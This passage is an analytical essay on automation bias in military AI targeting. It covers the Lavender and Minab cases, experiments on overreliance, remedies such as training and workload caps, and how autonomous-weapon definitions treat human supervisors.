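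Officers could have spent longer reviewing each of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At 20 minutes a name, the review would take about 12,300 hours, which 100 officers working eight hours a day could finish in just over two weeks. Commanders may have thought two weeks too long at the start of a war, but that would have been a judgment about priorities, not a limit of human attention.

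The reported cut to Central Command's civilian-harm team matters because staffing limits the time available for each target. If the team had tried to review all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten people working without a break would have had about 14 minutes per target, while one person would have had 86 seconds.

These calculations are rough. Nobody has shown that 20 minutes is enough, and a mobile launcher may have driven away by then. Reviewers also need training and access to recent imagery, so an army could not assign just any 42 people. The calculations also assume that reviewing starts when the war does, but planners can check a fixed site months ahead. A rush on the first day could explain a hasty check of a moving launcher, but it is a much weaker explanation for missing a wall that had stood for about ten years, unless someone added the Minab site to the list at the last minute.

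Careful checking would also not prevent the danger that Shereshevsky considers more profound than automation bias, which is that AI lets armed forces attack far more targets. The law of war permits them to attack lawful targets but does not require them to, and they leave many alone, sometimes only because they lack the capacity to attack them all. He compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Checking 50 targets for 20 minutes each would take less than 17 hours, so three reviewers could keep up. Even if every target were correct and every strike lawful, total destruction would be far greater than before.

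Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such software, or would attack as many targets as its staff could find. In the second case, the software matters less than the policy behind it.

### Telling deference from tempo

An officer's 20-second approval of a target looks the same whether the officer trusts the software or is keeping to a schedule. Armed forces that keep fairly ordinary records could use them to tell the difference.

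| Record | If individual officers defer to the software | If commanders set the tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check on busy and quiet days | Short on both | Longer on quiet days |
| Time per check for different officers under the same orders | Varies widely | Similar for everyone |
| Time spent on targets that people proposed | Longer than for the software's targets | Equally short |
| Imagery and raw intelligence opened before approval | Officers had time to open them but did not | Officers had no time or no access |
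| Orders and staffing | Orders required checks that officers skipped | Orders waived checks, or too few people had to do them |
| Rejected targets | Officers reject few, and nobody interferes | Superiors reinstate rejected targets or press for more |

No single row is conclusive. Short checks on quiet days could be a habit left over from a busier month, when officers learned to check in 20 seconds. Comparing these officers with those who joined after that month would help. The approval rate alone is almost useless, because officers would also approve nearly everything if the software were very good.

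The published account of Gaza mainly covers the orders, which suggest that commanders were responsible. In the Minab case, the reported staff cuts and lack of time also suggest this. The finding of over-reliance on AI is ambiguous because it could mean that an officer skipped a check or that a headquarters had stopped providing for one. The interviews with service members may clarify this, although people explaining a disaster afterwards have reasons to remember being short of time.

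The ship case looks most like individual deference, since one analyst handled one report and the published accounts mention no deadline. But some long-serving intelligence officials told CNN that AI pressures analysts to produce and pass on intelligence faster, according to 444.hu's *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (2026). The chatbot's log would show how long the analyst had the answer before sending it on, and whether the analyst asked where it came from.

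## What reduces overreliance

The right remedy depends on why people approve a machine's proposals so quickly. A different display or better training might help if officers trust the software too much, but a better display will change very little if their commanders have waived the check or left one person to do the work of ten.

A remedy can also replace overreliance with aversion. Kahn and colleagues, who tested the West Point cadets, point out that reducing automation bias need not increase algorithm aversion. A good test therefore measures both overreliance and aversion, but many measure only one. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and found that the most common measure was agreement with wrong advice. Eleven of the experiments concerned healthcare and five national security.

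### Adding a human approver

People checking a machine's answer often judge less well than people working alone, so the simplest remedy, requiring a person's approval, may not reduce overreliance.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 online participants in the United States looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. On the questions the AI got wrong, people working without it chose the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw its suggestion with an ordinary explanation or a statement of its uncertainty did so only 8% of the time, which made them a poor check on its errors.

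Expertise reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which highly experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The Patriot accidents show the same weakness in combat. In some of them, according to Kahn and colleagues at CSET, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track.

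Adding a second person may not reduce overreliance either. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. A warning aid missed six events and gave six false instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. On average they missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference.

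The partners had 75 multiplication problems to do, so a partner with nothing else to do might have caught more. But they watched the same screen as the pilot and shared responsibility for it, and people often make less effort when they share responsibility. An officer who countersigns a colleague's approval after looking at the same label is in much the same position.

### Changing the display

Designers have tried to make people think before they accept advice, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions, in which participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. The approach comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

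Another approach is to show more of the machine's reasoning, or how sure it is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested both on 131 Australian students, using a task designed with advice from the Australian defence department. For each of 200 missions, the students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, helped by software that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and how it had accounted for conditions such as rain. About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (60%).

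| Change | People accepted wrong advice | People answered correctly when the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing in place of ordinary explanations (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% | About 72% → 67% |
| More detail about the software's reasoning (Tatasciore and colleagues) | 28% → 27% | 86% → 91% |
| "Somewhat" in place of "highly" confident (Tatasciore and colleagues) | 36% → 26% | 91% → 87% |

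The figures of 72% and 67% are estimates. Across all questions, people scored 56% with ordinary explanations and 57% with cognitive forcing, a difference small enough to be chance. Since forcing helped so much when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered scores slightly when the AI was right. So it reduced overreliance without clearly improving the overall result. An armed force might still want it if a wrong strike is much worse than a missed one.

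More detail about the reasoning made the students faster and more accurate, but the whole gain came from accepting more correct advice, so it reduced aversion but not overreliance. The confidence labels made students more suspicious of some advice and less suspicious of the rest, and students who saw them did no better overall. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, similar information made pilots less prone to automation bias when dealing with ice on the aircraft, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including correct advice.

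The confidence labels in the student experiment were also accurate, which a real classifier's may not be once the enemy changes its camouflage.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer has its own problems. In an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues that Romeo and Conti describe, doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate, but wrong answers misled them more. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer, or came to trust the AI too much after it agreed with them. Holbrook's participants also judged first, and still often deferred to the robot. With targeting software, an officer could judge an object before seeing its label, but could not search all the footage first, because the software is meant to save that work.

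### Why explanations can raise misplaced trust

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations of a system's output often make the system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), another review, reports that two common kinds of explanation, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, had no effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately.

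Explanations can fail to reduce overreliance, partly because people treat the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Explanations also steer attention. In an experiment with 92 radiologists that Romeo and Conti describe, coloured maps showed which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they encouraged overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists looked at the coloured areas and neglected the rest. Long or technical explanations also take effort to follow, which leaves less effort for checking the AI's output.

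When bad data lead a system to a wrong recommendation, an explanation based on the same data will support it. Software that recommended the school in Minab as a target could have explained, correctly, that its records placed the building inside a military compound. That explanation would have given an officer more reason to approve the strike.

Explanations reduce overreliance more when they make the answer easy to check. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions, chiefly when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. If the AI draws its route on the maze, for example, a person only has to follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall. A targeting display could similarly show the dated image that a record is based on next to the newest image of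 the same place. The reported changes to Maven instead have the software recheck its own intelligence.

Nobody seems to have tested such a display on targeting officers. Explanations reduced aversion among the Israeli personnel, but the published summary does not show whether the explanations helped anyone reject a wrong target.

Showing officers the data without a recommendation may be no safer than giving them one. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested both approaches with simulated uncrewed vehicles. Without a recommendation, people seemed to study the data more closely, but they decided more slowly and less accurately.

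People also need a reason to examine the detail that software provides. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, extra detail helped people reject wrong advice from software they knew to be unreliable. It did not help them reject wrong advice from reliable software, apparently because they did not examine the detail closely enough.

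### Training with failures

Training can supply that reason. Skitka gave her students one of three kinds of instruction:

- Those who learned that they could verify the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six false ones.
- Those who learned that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement.
- Those who also learned about automation bias, and how to avoid it, followed 2.59.

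Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference. The best-trained group still followed more than four in ten false instructions, and no kind of training reduced how many events students missed when the aid did not alert them. A course on automation bias may therefore do little to help operators notice targets or civilians that software fails to flag.

Experiencing an automation failure may reduce overreliance more than hearing about one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with the help of an automated aid. Those who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though this did not eliminate overreliance.

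Seeing a system fail in training can also make people averse to using it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues with 116 people. Participants who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Instructors should therefore mix failures with successes from the start. They also have to make failures more frequent in training than in real use, because a trainee using software that is wrong once in 100 cases might finish a course without seeing an error. Trainees should know the real rate, or they may leave with too low an opinion of the software.

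None of these experiments tested soldiers. Christianson and colleagues recommend that armed forces train operators on how people come to trust machines, monitor operators as well as the AI, and introduce systems gradually. These proposals are sensible and come from people with military experience, but Christianson and colleagues did not test them.

### Practice and handing the task back

Practising without the system preserves the knowledge that an operator needs to check it. The evidence that this reduces overreliance is indirect. Romeo and Conti find that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. In one of their studies, with 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those who diagnosed better at the start were less likely to agree with false advice. Soldiers who stay good at sorting tracks by hand may benefit in the same way.

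Adaptive automation builds such practice into the work by returning a task to the person at intervals, or when the person's performance drops. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this over three half-hour sessions, using simulated cockpit tasks much like those in the 1992 Navy report. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at noticing when the software monitoring the gauges failed. Some participants then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the software took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had used the software throughout.

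Ten minutes of manual work is a small burden, but returning the task to the crew during an attack would add work when they are least able to handle it. A battery could instead sort tracks manually on a quiet afternoon while the software runs in the background, then compare the two sets of labels. This would show the crew where the software is better than they are as well as where it is worse, so it might also reduce aversion to the software.

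Some tasks should stay with the machine. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who are ordered to keep their hands off the control stick when launching from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely. She adds that requiring human control can increase the load on people already under stress.

### Making people answer for the decision

People who expect to have to justify a decision might check automation more carefully. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but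 they may have been more careful to begin with.

The experiment may have added little to the accountability that airline pilots already have. Romeo and Conti describe a similar result from a study of 93 people choosing job candidates. Reminding participants of their responsibility did not make them check the AI more, but telling them about its possible errors did.

What people are accountable for also matters. An officer accountable for speed has a reason to check less. One accountable only for results may reject every doubtful target, or may agree with the software because wrongly overruling it would look worse than wrongly agreeing with it. An officer accountable for the process would have to explain which images they opened, what they compared and why they accepted the label. This gives them a reason to do those things whatever the outcome, but neither the experiment with students nor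 the one with pilots tested this kind of accountability on soldiers or compared it directly with accountability for results.

### Limits on workload

Armed forces could also set minimum review times, cap the number of targets or vehicles per person, require independent checks and record how often people override the software. No published study seems to have tested these measures in a working military headquarters, so the case for them rests on related experiments and arithmetic.

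More time seems to reduce overreliance. Romeo and Conti describe a 40-person experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people relied more on the AI's answer when they had less time to decide after seeing it, and trusted their own judgment more when they had more time to look beforehand. But an officer can wait out a minimum review time while thinking about something else, so it should come with a list of evidence to open.

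A cap on the number of targets each officer reviews makes a minimum review time harder to evade. At 20 minutes per target, an officer can review 24 in an eight-hour shift. If the software proposes 200, the commander has to find more officers, delay some strikes or openly suspend the rule. Without a cap, each officer quietly spends less time on each target. The cap on vehicles per supervisor should be based on tests of whether supervisors catch wrong targets, because a supervisor can keep many drones flying while examining very little.

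As with the two Patriot radars, a second check helps most when it is independent. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of wrong targets. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same wrong target only 9% of the time. If the second reviewer always follows the first, they will still miss 30%. To keep the checks independent, the second reviewer should not see the first one's answer and, ideally, should use a different source. But if each reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of valid targets and either can block a strike, the two together will reject almost 10% of valid targets.

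Override and approval rates alone do little to distinguish good software from careless officers. Planting errors among the software's proposals would help. Airport security staff already have to find fake weapons that software inserts into X-ray images of luggage. If targeting software is wrong once in 100 cases, an officer who reviews 50 targets a day sees a real error only about every other day. Adding two planted errors a day would raise the share of wrong proposals to about 5%. Commanders could then measure how many planted errors the officer catches, and errors would no longer be so rare that officers stop expecting them. The headquarters would need a very reliable way to stop planted targets from being sent to a weapon.

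### When slower review costs lives

Officers may object that these measures take time and that delays also kill people. In missile defence, they are largely right. According to US Army guidance from 2002, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the time for engagement decisions is "very limited" once Patriot has classified a track as a ballistic missile. A second reviewer or a compulsory pause could use up that time and leave the people under the missile undefended.

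Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that automating decisions works when an algorithm can take account of all the known constraints and reach an answer quickly, but becomes brittle in conditions nobody foresaw. Automation is therefore better suited to identifying a ballistic missile on a steep, fast path, which is a fairly well-defined problem, than a damaged friendly jet with a silent transponder, though the crew may have only a minute to decide in either case.

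For missile defence, the better remedies are therefore those applied before an engagement, because they take no time from the crew during an attack. An army can narrow the rules by which software recognises a missile, load the identification codes, connect the battery to the wider air picture and choose an operating mode that suits the air traffic. It can also train crews for system failures and have them practise manual operation.

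Deciding how long to review is harder when targets can move. Suppose software proposes 100 parked missile launchers, of which 90 are real and ten are lorries. A 20-minute review would catch 60% of the lorries, but each vehicle has a 2% chance of driving away in any minute. About a third would leave before the review ended, including 30 real launchers that may fire later. The review would spare about seven lorries, counting those that drove off. Whether it is worthwhile depends on who is in the lorries and what the launchers can hit. A two-minute check of one recent image might be the better choice.

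For 100 buildings with the same error rate, the same review would spare six wrong targets and lose none of the 90 right ones, because buildings do not move. The objection is weak even when an attack on buildings depends on surprise, because planners can review the list beforehand without revealing the date.

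## What counts as an autonomous weapon when a human supervises it

Most official definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether the machine can choose and attack a target without a person's approval. Official definitions do not consider whether a person reviews a target for 20 minutes or two seconds. Critics object that an army can therefore call a system supervised even when the supervisor has no real influence on what it attacks.

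Whether a weapon counts as autonomous has practical consequences. The Pentagon's 2023 policy created a working group to help senior officials review autonomous weapons, DefenseScoop reports. An international ban would apply only to weapons that met the ban's definition.

### The working definitions

Under US Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which someone can override, so an autonomous weapon still counts as autonomous when a human supervises it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

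The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version dropped the word "human". The lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive still defines an operator as a person, so the change has little effect.

The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a nonexistent rule requiring a human in the loop.

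The American wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive seems to be public, so the 2023 definitions apparently still apply.

In a 2026 paper that Sari quotes, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, similarly describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention".

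The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has changed the wording of its definition several times. In 2025 its draft covered weapons that could "select and engage a target" without a human user's intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute over whether to add the word "identify". Adding a function can narrow the definition, because a weapon qualifies only if it performs every listed function without human intervention. If "identify" were added, a government could argue that an operator who describes a type of tank to a drone has already identified the target, and that the drone is therefore not autonomous.

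The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) includes the word "identify" in its definition, but tries to close a loophole by stating that a weapon can still qualify if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. It also covers weapons that only damage objects, despite the word "lethal" in the group's name.

The group revised the text again in June and September 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC calls the July draft of the definition "workable and principled" and urges governments not to narrow it. The definition is not yet law. On 21 November governments agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on these weapons but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

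In 2018, China proposed a much narrower definition to the UN group, with five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of the circumstances, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict them little.

The United Kingdom has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, and Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* mentions the government's reluctance to adopt one. British military doctrine from 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent. No weapon in service at the time met that standard.

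| Definition | What decides whether a weapon fits | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| US, autonomous | It can select and engage targets after activation without an operator | What the machine can do |
| US, operator-supervised | The same, but an operator can override it | What the machine can do, and what the person could do |
| US, semi-autonomous | Its intended use is only against targets an operator has selected | How people use it, and what the person has done |
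| ICRC | It selects and engages targets without human intervention | What the machine does |
| UN group, September 2026 | It is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention | What the machine can do |
| China, 2018 | It has all five characteristics, including that nobody can stop it | What the machine can do, and what people cannot do |

The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon comes closest to assessing the person's contribution, since it requires an operator to have selected the target. But none of the definitions specifies how much an operator must know or consider for this to count as selecting.

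### A weapon that could act alone but does not

Many weapons can act more independently than their owners allow. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. On that reading of the US directive, the Altius is semi-autonomous as long as its owner requires an operator's approval to attack.

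The UN group's chair took the opposite view in September 2026. According to an unofficial, automatic UN transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. The Altius would therefore be autonomous even if no army ever let it attack without approval, and a Patriot battery would be autonomous even in semi-automatic mode.

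A test based on what a weapon can do is easier for outsiders to apply than one based on how it is used, because they can examine the weapon without knowing its owner's orders. But it also covers weapons whose autonomous functions nobody uses, and a software update can quickly change whether a weapon qualifies. A test based on use better reflects what happens in battle, but an army can change how it uses a weapon by issuing a secret order.

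A weapon's behaviour can be hard to classify from a short description. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* gives it as an example of an autonomous weapon in the field. But if Bullfrog only aims the firearm, and a marine has to choose the drone and pull the trigger, it is semi-autonomous in that use.

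The boundary also depends on what counts as a group of targets. The US directive's examples are "particular" groups, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and the UN chair drew a similar line. The people planning an attack have chosen the targets if they picked out a particular formation themselves, but the weapon is autonomous if they specify a category and it determines which objects in that category to attack.

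Just Security describes a case that would test this line. A brigade launches drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones can't tell those tanks from others nearby, the order to attack particular tanks becomes, in practice, an order to attack any tank in the area. The drones then select which tanks to attack, although the brigade thought it had already done so.

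### Reports of drones attacking without a link

Losing a radio link does not by itself make a drone autonomous. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target after the link failed, but an operator had already selected that target, as with a "fire and forget" missile. This is very different from a drone that loses its link and then looks for a target.

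Two reports from Ukraine in the summer of 2026 may describe the second kind. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* summarises both. The first, from 10 June, claimed that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets with no human in the loop. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said the drones had lost their communications link and relied on onboard AI, reportedly killing Russian soldiers.

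If his account is accurate, these drones meet the American, ICRC and UN definitions. But a developer has an interest in showing that such drones work. The summary also doesn't explain how anyone knew what the drones had attacked after losing contact, or whether operators had marked any targets beforehand. Wreckage, recordings from the drones or video from another aircraft could help answer both questions.

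In the second case, from July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found an Nvidia chip and cameras on board but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone's guidance was fully autonomous.

This evidence is better because it includes a physical object. It suggests nobody was steering the drone, unless the explosion destroyed an antenna. But it does not show that the drone chose its target. A drone can fly to coordinates someone entered before launch, using its cameras to compare the ground with a stored map. Many cruise missiles have also attacked fixed coordinates without an operator's guidance, and nobody says this makes them autonomous weapons under these definitions. The software on the chip would be much more informative, particularly if it contained a list of object types to attack.

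A UN report in 2021 described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this. In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous. CSIS says that no one has fielded a drone with true "end-to-end" autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It may be using two standards, one for a drone that plans its whole mission and one for a drone that only chooses and attacks a target. A drone that meets the second standard counts as autonomous under most of the official definitions.

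The reports make it plausible that both sides have used drones that select targets, but do not establish how often or how well. They also do not show that an operator with a working link would have selected more carefully.

### Why targeting software falls outside most definitions

Decision-support software is not a weapon, although it can choose far more targets than any of these drones. The UN text of December 2025 covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology, and the US directive covers "weapon systems". A program that puts a building on a list does not apply force to it. Someone has to approve the building as a target and send an aircraft or missile. That aircraft or missile is usually at most semi-autonomous, because a person has selected its target.

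Sari defends the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support software. The law of war has special rules for weapons, and an autonomous weapon applies force directly, while decision-support software informs a person who may then use force. Without a boundary of this kind, a definition of weapons could include weather forecasts and maps, which also influence attacks.

But he describes target selection as a process in which people and machines repeatedly narrow a pool of candidates, and the boundary leaves out much of that process. A drone usually performs only a late step, such as matching an object to a description. Software at headquarters can do much more of the narrowing. For example, it might examine 10,000 objects and propose 100, of which an officer rejects five. The software has excluded 9,900 objects, yet legally the officer selected the remaining 95 targets.

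CSIS wants the Pentagon to include targeting software in its definition of an autonomous weapon. Its proposed definition covers any agent, whether in a munition or in command software, that is "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator". This would include software that independently orders drones to attack. It would still exclude software whose target list an officer must approve, because that software cannot carry out the attack alone.

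CSIS also describes its proposal more broadly, as covering any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This could include the list, but it could also include software that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers, so it would be of little use in deciding which systems need special review. The narrower wording does not address the problem of hasty approval.

### When approval adds nothing

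Critics of current definitions can make their case in five steps:

1. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if a person has selected its targets.
2. Selecting means choosing between alternatives, including the alternative of not attacking.
3. A supervisor who lacks the time, information or disposition to refuse will approve almost anything the machine proposes.
4. The machine's selection then settles whom the weapon attacks.
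5. A system in which this happens works as an autonomous weapon, even if the army calls it semi-autonomous.

The second step uses the ordinary meaning of "selection." Sari writes that selection requires alternatives, criteria for comparing them, and a decision to prefer some over others. The third step reflects a concern about rubber-stamping that was also raised in The Cipher Brief. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation attributes rubber-stamping to time pressure and automation bias.

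One way to test the fourth step is to imagine replacing the supervisor with a timer that approves every target after 20 seconds. If the army would still attack the same targets, the supervisor is not selecting them.

A low approval rate does not prove that the supervisor was selecting targets. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which ten are wrong, and two officers each approve 90. One officer rejects ten at random, on average nine right targets and one wrong one. The other uses the evidence and rejects eight wrong targets and two right ones. Only the second officer selected targets based on what they were, which reduced the share of wrong targets on the list from 10% to about 2%. The first officer's list is still 10% wrong on average.

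People still chose the area, the types of target and the software, but this does little to justify the current labels, because people make the same choices before launching an autonomous weapon. The UN text states explicitly that setting target parameters does not exclude a weapon from its definition.

The comparison with an autonomous weapon fails in one respect, because the attacks stop if the approving officer leaves the room. Even an inattentive officer can obey an order to cease fire. The ability to stop attacks may matter a great deal when a war is about to end or spread, but it does not help someone wrongly listed as a target while attacks continue.

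### Replies to the argument

Governments review a weapon's legality while they are developing or buying it, so they need to know whether it counts as autonomous before anyone uses it. At that stage they could not apply a definition that depends on how well an operator supervises the weapon, because no operator has yet used it long enough to become tired or complacent.

This reply is a good argument against considering a supervisor's disposition, but a weaker one against considering time and information. Before any target appears, planners can calculate how much time and information a supervisor will have from the number of proposals, the size of the staff and the contents of the display. If one officer has to review 200 proposals in eight hours, the officer has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. If opening and comparing the images takes three minutes, even the most attentive officer cannot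 review them all properly.

A fixed minimum decision time would be even easier to check, but a person could meet it without properly assessing the target. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that US law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds approving each of Lavender's targets took four times as long. Five seconds may be enough to notice that an incoming object is turning away, but not to find out who lives in a house.

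A related reply is that a definition cannot depend on an operator's state of mind. Otherwise, the same drone would change from semi-autonomous to autonomous when its operator became exhausted. Manufacturers could not label it, and governments could not count how many autonomous weapons they had.

This argument is also partly convincing, but a definition can depend on conditions of use without depending on anyone's thoughts. Under the US directive, for example, a weapon's classification can already depend on whether an operator has selected the target. The definition could refer to what an operator would need to see and how long it takes to look, without including whether a particular operator was paying attention.

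Others say that poor supervision is misuse and doesn't change how a weapon is classified, just as a rifle fired without looking is still a rifle. The UN group's December 2025 text takes this approach to automation bias. It calls for governments to reduce the bias through measures during a weapon's development and use, and does not mention it in the definition.

The comparison with a rifle is fair if the crew could have supervised properly but did not, and much weaker if nobody could have. Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK, a group critical of armed drones, told Computer Weekly that automating too many functions can leave operators unable to monitor the process properly or override it. If a display shows only a label and the next proposal arrives ten seconds later, an operator who fails to check is using the system as its designers intended. Calling this misuse would blame the operator for a decision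 the designers and commanders made.

In several of the experiments, cadets and soldiers ignored or resisted a machine's advice. Anyone who claims that a human approver always accepts what the machine recommends has to explain these results.

These results are a good answer to that sweeping claim, but the five-step argument does not depend on the claim. The argument applies only if a supervisor cannot or will not refuse. Since deference seems to depend partly on whether people can check the evidence, armies should measure how supervisors behave with each system instead of assuming they will defer or resist.

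Measuring the share of wrong targets that supervisors catch would not provide an obvious point at which to stop calling a weapon autonomous. The research does not show whether the label should change at 20% or 60%, so any threshold would be a policy choice. A threshold would also create odd incentives. An army that had to call a system autonomous because its supervisors caught too few errors might hire better supervisors or decide that it no longer needed any.

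A narrower version of the argument survives these replies. A system works as an autonomous weapon if even a diligent operator, with the staff, time and information the army provides, could not reject the wrong targets it selects. Under this definition, an officer's carelessness does not affect whether the system counts as an autonomous weapon. Evaluators could apply the definition before a war by giving capable officers a realistic workload that includes some wrong targets.

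### Applying the definitions to four cases

The last column of the table uses this narrower test. The entries for the target lists assume that a person has to approve each target before anyone sends a weapon.

| Case | US directive | ICRC wording | UN group's text | Could a diligent supervisor refuse a wrong target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence battery in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Autonomous | Sometimes, if there is time and other evidence |
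| Drone that loses its link and continues | Semi-autonomous if an operator had picked the target, autonomous if the drone looks for one | Autonomous only if the drone picks the target | Autonomous if it is able to pick its own target, even if it did not do so this time | Only before the link failed |
| Target list approved in seconds | Software is not a weapon | Software is not a weapon | Software is not a weapon | Probably not, unless someone checked the targets earlier |
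| The same list reviewed at length | Software is not a weapon | Software is not a weapon | Software is not a weapon | Yes, if reviewers can see independent evidence |

Probably none of the four would count under China's 2018 criteria. People can switch off the battery and withdraw the list. The drone might be impossible to stop after losing its link, but to meet the criteria it would also have to kill regardless of circumstances and develop new abilities by itself.

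The missile-defence battery is the clearest case of an autonomous weapon under the other definitions, although governments may later treat it differently. The UN group's December text allows certain types of system to be excluded, and air defences are obvious candidates because many countries already use them. Whether a weapon is autonomous is also a poor measure of its danger. Sari notes that systems such as Phalanx have mostly attacked missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. A target list of houses in a crowded city falls outside the definition, although it may put many more civilians at risk.

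For the drone, investigators would need to know what a person last chose and when. An operator who marked a particular truck before the link failed selected the target, but if the operator told the drone to attack trucks along a road, the drone selected the target, even if the link worked until impact. Losing the link would only make that second attack harder to stop.

The two lists have the same status under all three official definitions. The length of the review alone doesn't distinguish them under the narrower test either, because an officer can spend a long time on the wrong evidence and miss the errors. A short review could be adequate if other people had checked the evidence the day before and the officer only needed to confirm that nothing had changed.

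Suppose the army then removed the approval step and sent the list straight to its armed drones. The software and the drones would probably form an autonomous weapon under all three definitions. If the officer had been hastily approving everyone on the list, the drones would attack the same people as before.

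## Rules on human control and the responsibility of a deferring operator

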